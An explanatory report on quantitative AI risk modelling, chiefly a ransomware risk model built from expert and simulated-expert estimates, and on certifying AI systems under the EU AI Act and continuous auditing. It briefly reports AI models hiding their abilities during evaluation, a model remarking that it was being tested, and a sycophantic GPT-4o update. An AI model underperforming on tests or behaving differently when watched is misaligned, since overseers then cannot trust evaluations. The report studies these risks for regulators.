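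A regulator can also use the sum to compare safeguards. If better defences returned step 2 to 0.4, the loss would fall to about $52 million. Returning step 1 to 0.5 would reduce it only to about $65 million. A capability threshold indicates when safeguards are due, but not how much each one would reduce the harm.

The expected loss is $78 million if every attacker can use the model without restrictions. Murray and colleagues also assume unrestricted access, because determined users still get past the safeguards of leading models, but they note that a further factor could represent the chance of getting access. If that chance were one in four in the example, the expected loss would be 0.25 × 78 + 0.75 × 20, or about $34 million. The regulator's earlier scenarios would enter the risk model through this factor. It would be close to 1 in a future where anyone can download a leading model, and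 lower where a supplier can suspend an attacker's account.

### Asking experts

Nobody has measured how a benchmark score changes a criminal's chance of success, so the figures in the "With AI" column have to come from judgement. A common way to collect judgements is the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Murray and colleagues use a variant called the IDEA protocol, which has four stages:

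1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the model and makes private estimates with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group meets to talk about the largest disagreements, with experienced forecasters asking questions.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates.

The experts do not have to agree or change their minds. For each estimate, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in that range. Choosing the range before the best guess, and then rating their confidence in it, is meant to counter overconfidence.

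The questions tie each factor to a benchmark. An expert might be asked how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if it had an AI model that could reliably solve a given benchmark task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. The organisers ask about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives them a curve relating task difficulty to the probability of success. If experts put step 2 of the worked example at 0.5 for the third task and 0.6 for the fifth, the estimate for a model that can solve the fourth would be about 0.55. When a new model comes out, its developer can run the benchmark and read the new probabilities off the curve without reconvening the experts.

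The process takes a lot of work. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to consider ten factors at five levels, which meant 50 sets of estimates per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. In the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI put the work on that scenario at $10,000 and eight weeks.

### How good the estimates are

Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by giving him a baseline model in which they had falsified three of the 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three. They had raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and lowered the third from 90% to 25%. He objected to all three. For the first he suggested about 60%, much closer to the original 50% than to the false 85%.

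The test shows that a reviewer can notice a wrong entry instead of deferring to the organisers. But it involved only one person, who knew that the model might contain false values. Murray and colleagues publish only his comments on the three altered steps, so a reader can't tell how often he objected to genuine estimates. They worry that finished estimates may still anchor reviewers. Recognising a bad figure for a familiar kind of crime is also easier than estimating how much a future AI system will help criminals.

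The falsified entries show why reviewers should check steps as well as totals. The three original values multiply to 0.32 and the false ones to 0.19, so the total would have been about 40% too low. One step had fallen by more than two thirds, but the errors partly cancelled.

Some of the nine experts in the ransomware study made errors. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. None of this shows whether the group was right, since all nine could have been wrong in the same direction.

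Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so it was largest for AI systems that nobody had yet seen.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human panel with a language model playing five cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but the simulated quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied, these differences compound, and the two estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The language model also sometimes assigned a lower risk to a more capable AI, which the question ruled out. Its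 estimates expressed less uncertainty than the human ones, particularly about advanced systems, so someone who relied on it alone would probably underestimate the worst outcomes.

### Combining the estimates

Multiplying the experts' best guesses hides their uncertainty, and the result can also be wrong on average. Suppose the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million, but it could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as $9.5 million. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose mean is

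(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Here that is (0.5 + 8 + 9.5) / 6, or $3 million. Using this figure would raise the expected loss without AI in the worked sum from $20 million to $30 million, even though the best guess hasn't changed.

Assessors use Monte Carlo simulation to combine whole curves. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, 100,000 in the ransomware model. If 30% of the runs give a loss above $100 million, the assessors can report a 30% chance that the expected annual loss exceeds $100 million. A regulator could compare that chance with a limit it had set in advance.

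Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the relationships between that person's estimates. For example, one expert might expect 40 actors and a 2% success rate, while another expects 80 actors and a 10% success rate. With four attempts per actor and $2 million in damage per success, their estimates are $6.4 million and $64 million, which average about $35 million. If the computer drew each value independently, it would sometimes combine one expert's number of actors with the other's success rate. The average would then fall to about $29 million, because the draws would ignore that the expert who expects more actors also expects a higher success rate.

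The spread of results represents the experts' uncertainty about the average year, not how bad a single year could be. If a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, the experts' ranges may omit them, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Results for cyberattacks

In the ransomware scenario, organised criminal groups attack small businesses. Without AI, the estimate was 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, for a total of about $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues checked this against what is known about the criminals' income. The figures imply ransoms of about $210,000 a year per gang member, before costs. If everyone in the ransomware business earned that much, global ransom payments would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close to an estimate of $813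 million for 2024.

They estimated the effect of AI at two levels of ability: the best performance on the two benchmarks as of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could do every task in both. With the simulated experts, the most likely loss in the ransomware scenario was $103 million at the first level and $196 million at the second. But the ranges were very wide. At the first level, the middle 90% of results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. AI systems have improved a lot since October 2025, so the estimates at that level describe an earlier generation.

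The estimated risk at the October 2025 level was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts pointed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The main factor behind the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. Two pairs of scenarios were designed to show whether AI lets attackers move on to larger targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this, and the evidence from the infrastructure pair was mixed.

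In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This may be because unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers, or because of a flaw in the estimates. The baseline allowed for rare, very large values, but the language model often gave narrower and more even ranges, which lowered the average regardless of AI's actual effect. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers but hope the numbers will be useful for comparisons. These two cases suggest that even the estimated direction of a change needs checking.

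SaferAI's post also reports that AI changes which step is hardest for attackers in the ransomware scenario, which human experts estimated. Without AI, attackers are more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights than at spreading to other machines. With late-2025 AI, the reverse is true. This matters to defenders deciding where to spend money.

### When one step depends on another

Suppose an attack has two steps, and each succeeds 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second step succeeds 60% of the time when the first does, both succeed 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6).

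Such a dependence often has a common cause. For example, a third of firms might have weak defences, against which each step works 60% of the time, while no step ever works against the rest. Each step then succeeds 20% of the time across all firms. However, an attacker who has completed the first step must be inside a weak firm, so the second is now 60% likely to succeed. The error from ignoring this grows with the length of the chain. Treating five steps as independent gives a 0.03% chance that all succeed, while the true figure in this example is 2.6%, or 81 times higher.

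Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by asking experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one. They represent the scenario as a Bayesian network, which lets them add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a node that influences several steps. However, they treat the four main factors as independent, so the model does not account for a higher success rate attracting more criminals. If the success rate doubled and this drew in 50% more attackers, the loss would triple rather than double.

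The most serious common cause may be the tests themselves. If a model hides its abilities during evaluation, or the testers don't try hard enough to bring them out, every estimate based on the model's score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other single uncertainty once risk models include it.

Cross-impact analysis, which Koessler and Schuett encouraged AI companies to use, approaches dependence more directly. Experts estimate the probability of each event and then how it would change if each of the others happened. The answers have to fit together. If two events each have a 20% probability and the second rises to 60% when the first happens, its probability when the first does *not* happen must satisfy

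0.2 = 0.6 × 0.2 + p × 0.8,

which gives p = 0.1. An expert who thinks that figure should be higher has to change one of the others. Some sets of answers are impossible. If the first event has a probability of 40% and the second one of 20%, the second can't be 60% likely given the first, because then both would happen 24% of the time. Once the answers are consistent, analysts can simulate the events in turn, adjusting the odds of the rest each time one occurs.

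Cross-impact analysis covers events that don't form a chain, such as a trade war, a chip shortage and a merger between AI companies, but the number of questions grows quickly. A chain of ten steps needs ten probabilities, while ten events that could all affect one another need ten probabilities plus 90 conditional estimates. For the 14 variables in the 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues, asking even once about each variable's effect on each of the others would take 182 questions. Analysts therefore usually need to decide which influences matter before they ask for estimates, and a causal map is one way to decide.

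### Whether trees are too simple for AI

Koessler and Schuett did not recommend fault trees or event trees because they considered linear chains of yes-or-no events inadequate for a catastrophe. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapt both kinds of tree to AI. They argue that numbers give a full picture of the risk only when they are based on complete scenarios, and that real trade-offs require numbers. Trees connect scenarios to numbers because experts can estimate each branch. They agree that dependence between events is a problem and criticise published estimates of AI risk for neglecting it, but they address it by combining the trees with methods such as Bayesian networks.

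Murray and colleagues do this by placing small trees inside a larger network. They multiply the probabilities of the steps when an attacker needs all of them. When any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, they calculate the chance that at least one works. Two independent routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. If the attacker can try only one, the chance can't be higher than 0.3.

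Such networks usually include an extra term for unlisted routes, much like the "other" category Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first models simple. A 10% chance for unlisted routes would raise the 0.44 in the example to 0.50. Since AI may help attackers find new methods, leaving out this term is probably one of the more important simplifications to remove.

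Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Engineers can calculate the chance that a power grid fails because they know its components and how often each one breaks. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

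This objection is strongest when the harm starts inside the AI system. In a ransomware attack, the tree describes the steps criminals must take against a business, which they have taken thousands of times without AI. The AI changes the odds at each step. But if an AI system escapes human control, its own behaviour determines the steps, and there are no past cases to draw them from. SaferAI appears to accept this distinction, since its researchers wrote in the discussion below their post that they were taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control.

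Koessler and Schuett's objection to yes-or-no events also applies to the ransomware model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't represent partial success at a step, such as an attacker stealing only some of the data. It also can't represent feedback loops, because a Bayesian network has no cycles. They accept this limitation for one-year forecasts, but it is harder to defend over longer periods, as criminals and defenders respond to each other.

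### How finely to divide a scenario

Assessors could ask for a single probability that an attack succeeds, or they could split the attack into dozens of smaller steps. Experts told Murray and colleagues that narrow questions were easier to answer. Smaller steps also match benchmarks better, since a benchmark usually tests a narrow ability, and they show which part of an attack is hardest.

But splitting a step can leave something out. An expert asked whether a state could break into a network may draw on a general sense of how often states succeed by any method. If the expert instead estimates three particular methods, the total omits any others. Experts may also imagine different versions of each step, so that the combined estimate describes an attack that none of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it. They also leave a step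 whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

A commenter on SaferAI's post questioned whether the steps help. He suspected that researchers would get better estimates by describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly for the annual damage. The experts could consider that profitable attacks attract imitators, that victims improve their defences, and that governments may step in when losses mount, all of which a chain of multiplications leaves out. He added that if experts agree on each step but disagree about the total, the risk model hides their disagreement.

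The researchers replied that experts asked for a total risk estimate might each be thinking of a different scenario, and that a single figure wouldn't show where the risk comes from. They cited a textbook on expert judgement that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which estimates built from parts were better than direct ones. But they conceded that those studies might not apply to their models, and that errors in combining the parts could cancel out the benefit.

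The two sides agree that experts should explain their reasoning, and comparing the two kinds of estimate would resolve much of their remaining disagreement. SaferAI would like to collect both and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed models, but has not yet had the time or money. Until someone does, a regulator could easily ask each expert to estimate the total at the end of their work. A large gap between that answer and the calculated total would show that the model was missing something the expert thought important.

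### Other ways to build a risk model

SaferAI studies a few pathways in depth, while Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, aim for breadth and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they suppose it reaches the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. This can show, for example, how well a system would need to plan and reason before it could manipulate people on a large scale.

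For each pathway, the assessors then choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each covering roughly an order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood as the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability of harm given misuse. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the likelihood is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Bands show how imprecise the estimates are and let an assessor cover many more pathways. But a safeguard that halved a risk might leave it in the same band.

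Chin's pathway modelling, also from 2025, is qualitative. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors describe a catastrophic risk along seven dimensions, including intent, competence and reach, and then draw the causal steps from hazard to harm. This method is closest to the causal maps of the previous section, and its results could serve as a first draft for a numerical model. Murray and colleagues consider their own method easier to quantify because they choose measurable steps.

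Another approach is to estimate cost instead of probability. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents to identify typical attacks, asked experts which steps use at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Murray and colleagues think a simple cost model may describe AI's help more plainly, but they prefer probabilities because costs combine time, money and knowledge, which are hard to express in one unit.

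*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) focuses on programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. It splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the damage. In their model, the main obstacle is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without anyone clicking on it. A developer that accepted this analysis could test its AI models for the ability to find such flaws. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to help set limits on cyber risk.

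### Risk models and safety cases

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each one. Several AI companies have begun to make them. A developer might argue that its model can't help a novice attack a hospital, and support this with claims that the model lacks certain skills, that testing would have revealed them, and that filters block the relevant requests. Unlike a risk model, which follows events in the order they would happen, a safety case is organized as an argument.

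If the conclusion of a safety case depends on all of its claims, each claim has to be very reliable. With ten independent claims, each 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 60% certain. For the conclusion to be 99% certain, each claim would have to be about 99.9% certain. Wisakanto and colleagues add that one failed claim can invalidate the whole argument, and that developers may define the system's use narrowly enough to exclude inconvenient risks.

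Risk models have a similar weakness, as Murray and colleagues admit, since every estimate affects the total. But if one step in the worked example is twice as likely as the experts thought, the loss doubles and the model is still informative, whereas a developer may have no argument left if a filter in the safety case turns out not to work.

Touzet and colleagues want risk models to support safety cases, not be replaced by them. A claim that "the developer has identified the main hazards" is more convincing if someone has worked through the causal pathways. They also describe a possible division of labour in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

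A review of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations found that all five combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers don't yet understand their systems well enough to offer comparable guarantees, so for the worst harms, AI regulators have to rely more on probabilities than regulators in these industries do.

### Harms without a clear pathway

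Murray and colleagues intend their method for the four risks that the European Union's code of practice treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and they do not claim that it works for bias or for job losses caused by AI.

Multiplying attempts by success rates suits cyberattacks, which have an attacker, a sequence of steps that can fail, and a victim who can measure the loss. It makes little sense for job losses, which come from thousands of separate decisions by employers that no single failure would stop. The effects spread over years and depend on wages, retraining and government policy, which respond to the losses. The causal maps in the previous section are a better fit, though they give relative changes, not losses in dollars.

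This exclusion could mislead someone who adds up the available estimates. A government with dollar figures for cyberattacks but none for unemployment might spend too much on defending against cyberattacks. Even the nine cyber scenarios together don't cover the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because Murray and colleagues narrowed them to make them easier to estimate.

### Whether rough numbers are worth having

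SaferAI defends its uncertain figures by comparing them with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first systematic estimate of how likely reactor accidents are. In 1979, after much criticism, the American nuclear regulator withdrew its support for some of the findings. But the study had found that minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island the same year began with faults of that kind. Because the study stated its assumptions, other analysts could correct them one at a time. Regulators later set a numerical limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

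The commenter on SaferAI's post thought the comparison flattered the cybercrime model, because nuclear risk estimates rely much more on the model and less on expert judgement. Unlike a criminal, a pump does not change its behaviour because an earlier attack was profitable. Writing down assumptions is still useful in both cases. Two people who disagree about whether AI will make ransomware "significantly" worse may never find out why, but if one puts the second step at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, they know what to investigate.

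SaferAI has not yet compared its AI estimates with real incidents. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, then comparing those predictions with the results. One of their models also predicts that the number of ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt data will rise substantially per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see this rise. If it doesn't come, the estimates need revision. Even if it does, the cause will be hard to establish, because AI systems, criminals' methods and companies' defences will all have changed in the meantime.

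## One-time certification: what it assumes and where it fails

Risk modelers can revise their estimates whenever conditions change, but a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs a yes or a no. In many industries, buyers get that answer from a certificate. In one-time certification, someone finds once that a product meets set requirements, and everyone then relies on that finding without retesting.

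### What a certificate covers

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product or system meets set requirements, and its maker may carry it out. Certification is a written statement from an independent body that the requirements are met. In an audit, someone examines evidence such as records, logs and interviews against set criteria. An audit can lead to a certificate, but many end with a report to management.

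A certificate can apply to a product, a management process or a whole company. In aviation, a type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, while an air operator certificate covers an airline, including its staff, procedures and maintenance. For AI, the main process standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. Certifiers usually grant these certificates for three years and visit the organisation every year in between.

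An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a developer has a procedure for assessing risks, not that any of its models passed a test. The certificate may still be accurate even if one of those models leaks patient records. Buyers who see "certified" in an advertisement therefore need to ask what the certifier examined.

### Five premises

A product certificate is a reliable guide only if the system in use is the one the certifier tested. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. The model had the same name throughout, so a certificate issued in March would have seemed to cover the April version. A certifier could detect such a change by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, but behaviour also depends on the developer's standing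 instructions, the filters and the tools the model can use. A certificate tied to all of these would lapse with almost every update.

The certifier also has to know what people will use the system for. The European Union's AI Act assesses a system for its "intended purpose", which the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Suppose a manager pastes job applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, but perhaps nobody has tested the chatbot for it. The Act also requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but this helps only with uses that someone anticipated.

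Certification also needs an agreed standard. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Those standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, cites the delay as one reason companies found compliance harder than expected. Until a standard settles how accurate a CV-sorting tool must be, and for which applicants, two competent certifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

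One-time certification assumes that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran full emissions controls only during them. The cars passed, and the deception was discovered after researchers measured emissions on the road. An AI model could also behave differently under test, without anyone intending it. A 2025 test transcript from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the remark "I think you're testing me". Such a remark makes a good test result weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse.

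Finally, one-time certification assumes that a system's surroundings stay much the same. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it was raising false alarms. The software had not changed, but the pandemic had changed the mix of patients. Attackers can also change the surroundings. A certificate stating that a model's filters block all known workarounds becomes less useful as people find new ones.

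All five premises can hold for a while. A program that looks for one disease on one kind of scan, with fixed software and an accepted measure of accuracy, is a reasonable candidate for a certificate lasting several years. For a general-purpose model that its developer updates every few weeks, all five are doubtful from the start.

### The case for certificates

Certificates give companies legal certainty. A developer that knows the requirements in advance can plan its spending, and once it has a certificate, the certifier can't withdraw it at will. Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a body that withdraws a certificate must give its reasons, and the company can appeal. Investors would probably be more reluctant to fund a product that could lose its certificate at any time.

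A certificate also makes it easier to assign responsibility. It names a product, a set of requirements, a date and a certifier. If the product later harms someone, a court can ask whether the certifier missed a fault that existed on that date or the company introduced one afterwards. Because the certifier holds every product to the same requirements, buyers can also compare products.

The cost argument for one-time certification is partly that many users can share the results. Suppose 200 hospitals want the same diagnostic tool, and each would spend $50,000 testing it. Together they would spend $10 million, whereas a single certification might cost $500,000. Repeating the whole certification every year for five years would cost $2.5 million, still a quarter of the hospitals' total. Most of the saving comes from sharing the results, so it remains if the certifier tests more than once.

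### Aviation and medical devices

Older industries seldom rely on a single certification. After approving an aircraft's design, regulators certify each aircraft, and that certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains and inspects the aircraft as required. Manufacturers and airlines must report serious faults. If a fault makes a design unsafe, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or stop flying it. This system is called continuing airworthiness.

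The Boeing 737 MAX shows both why the system is necessary and how it can fail. The US regulator certified the aircraft in 2017 on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if a flight-control program wrongly pushed the nose down. Two crews could not recover, and 346 people died in crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. After the first crash, the regulator ordered a change to the flight manual. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second, and US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. Continued checking corrected the false assumption behind the original certificate, but not in time to prevent the second crash.

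In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a software change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

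Suppose a program detects strokes on scans from three makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to add a fourth make without a new review if the program finds at least 90% of strokes in 500 new scans. Teaching the program to find tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review. This works because the manufacturer can describe the update before making it. The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do only after training it, so it could write such a plan for routine fixes but would struggle to write one for the next generation.

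### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. General-purpose models come under separate rules, supported by a code of practice. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

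Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. It adds that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and stay outside the rules by avoiding significant design changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time.

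Once the rules apply, they combine continuous duties with occasional ones.

| Duty | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider | Throughout the system's life |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The provider or an outside body, depending on the use | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification |
| Renewal of a certificate (Article 44) | An outside body | At least every four or five years |
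| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider | While the system is in use |

The European Commission's *Article 9* calls risk management a "continuous iterative process". The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures to reduce them. The provider then reassesses the risks using data from the system's actual use. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving technical information. It does not cover a race between developers that shortens everyone's testing, as in the earlier causal map.

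Who assesses an AI system depends on its use. For seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit, the European Commission's *Article 43* has providers assess their own systems without an outside body. For the eighth, biometrics, a provider can do the same if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Products in Annex I follow their existing safety procedures, some of which involve a notified body. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

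A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider set out and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA takes a similar approach.

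One-time certification is weak against a series of small changes. Suppose a CV-sorting tool is equally accurate for men and women when its provider first assesses it, and the requirements allow an accuracy gap of two percentage points. Each monthly update then widens the gap by half a point. If the provider compares each version only with the previous one, every update looks harmless, but the gap exceeds two points at the fifth update and reaches six after a year. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would reveal the problem in time.

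Certificates under Article 44 of the EU AI Act last up to five years for products in Annex I and four for uses in Annex III, and a provider can renew them only after a new assessment. Only notified bodies issue these certificates, so a recruitment tool that its own provider assessed has no certificate to expire. Unless someone substantially modifies the tool, the Act never requires a second conformity assessment, even if the job market or the applicants change.

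Article 72 is meant to cover that gap. It requires the provider to collect and review experience of the system in use and to look for anything that needs correcting, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for these plans. How much the article achieves will depend on how specific the plans are, since a provider could meet a vague one just by counting complaints.

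The EU AI Act's duties for providers are much more iterative than one-time certification. Independent checks are less frequent, and for most uses in Annex III they are not required before sale. Regulators can still investigate a system and order its withdrawal, but they usually investigate only after someone notices a problem.

### Certifying one use at a time

Dynamic certification, a proposal for autonomous systems such as drones and delivery robots, would replace the single verdict with a list of permitted combinations of use and context. A drone might be allowed to deliver parcels in suburbs but not in city centres. Regulators and designers would lengthen or shorten the list as they learn more. The proposal is modelled on drug approval, where regulators first allow a medicine for a few patients under close supervision and widen access as evidence accumulates.

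The designers begin by describing the system's parts, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should withstand. They then test in three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a computer. In transitional testing, they take the system into realistic settings under close control and look for conditions that make it fail. In confirmatory testing, the system does its real job within the permitted uses while people monitor it. If something unexpected happens at any stage, the designers can return to an earlier one.

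In the proposal's example, a drone shares its delivery area with a robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio connection, it must land where it is, and might land on the robot. The designers divide the area into a grid and give the drone a probability p₁ of losing the connection at each step and p₂ of regaining it. This is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each move has several possible results with known probabilities. Here the designers leave p₁ and p₂ open so that a computer can find the drone's best strategy for a range of values.

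The designers first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal and calculate that the drone completes its delivery safely at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, they rerun the model with separate values. They might then allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, while flights in a city might require more signal towers or a better radio on the drone. In a city with rooftops where the drone can land safely, the limit becomes unnecessary, but the drone may have to wait a long time for the robot to move. The designers would then need to add battery charge to the model.

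This relaxes several of the five premises. The certifier doesn't need to know every use in advance, and new evidence about the surroundings changes the permission instead of contradicting it. But the drone's world is small enough to draw as a grid, while a language model's is not, and the 93% figure is only as reliable as the grid. The certifier also needs a way to keep the system within its permitted uses. A hospital could allow a model to summarise notes for doctors who check the summaries and forbid it to advise patients directly, but nobody could enforce such a limit on a model that anyone can download.

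### Continuous auditing

Another design keeps a fixed set of requirements and automates the checking. ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, sets out this approach in its technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, reports in its account of the method, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, that ordinary audits take place every six to twelve months. A fault that begins at a random time between audits would go unnoticed for three to six months on average.

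ETSI divides the work into six steps, A0 to A5, and illustrates them with a fictional company whose AI assistant summarises customers' messages and drafts replies. The danger is that personal data, such as names and phone numbers, will end up in the summaries or the system's logs.

In A0 (scoping), the company collects the applicable requirements, here from the AI Act and European data protection law, and combines them into one rule against readable personal data in outputs and logs. In A1 (operationalization), it makes the rule checkable by a computer by choosing a measure (the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data), a limit (0.5%) and a frequency (every week and whenever it deploys a new version). Stakeholders review and approve these choices once, and again after any significant change.

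The remaining steps form a loop. In A2 the computer collects samples and scans them, in A3 it compares the result with the limit, and in A4 it reports whether the system conforms. The example report gives a leak rate of 0.3%, which is a pass. In A5 the company follows up any failure, and the next round shows whether the repair worked. A new round can start on schedule or after an event such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly.

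The company can record the result itself, pass it to an outside assessor, or have a certification body monitor the data and renew or revoke a "living certificate" automatically. ETSI makes the company liable for the integrity of the evidence and the certification body for applying the rules correctly. A company that builds on someone else's model can also import its supplier's conformity status, so that the supplier's failures appear in the company's own report.

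ETSI's other example deals with changed surroundings. A program forecasts an online shop's sales, and a daily check compares recent data with the data used in training. The check uses the population stability index, which for categories i is

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is a category's share of the training data and qᵢ its share now. Suppose clothes, toys and tools made up 50%, 30% and 20% of past orders, and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The toys contribute nothing, and the index is

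(−0.2) × ln(0.6) + 0.2 × ln(2) ≈ 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24.

In ETSI's example, the index reaches 0.27 and has been above the company's limit of 0.20 for three days in a row. The system therefore becomes temporarily non-conformant, and the company has eight days to retrain it on recent data. The index shows that the orders have changed, but not that the forecasts have become worse.

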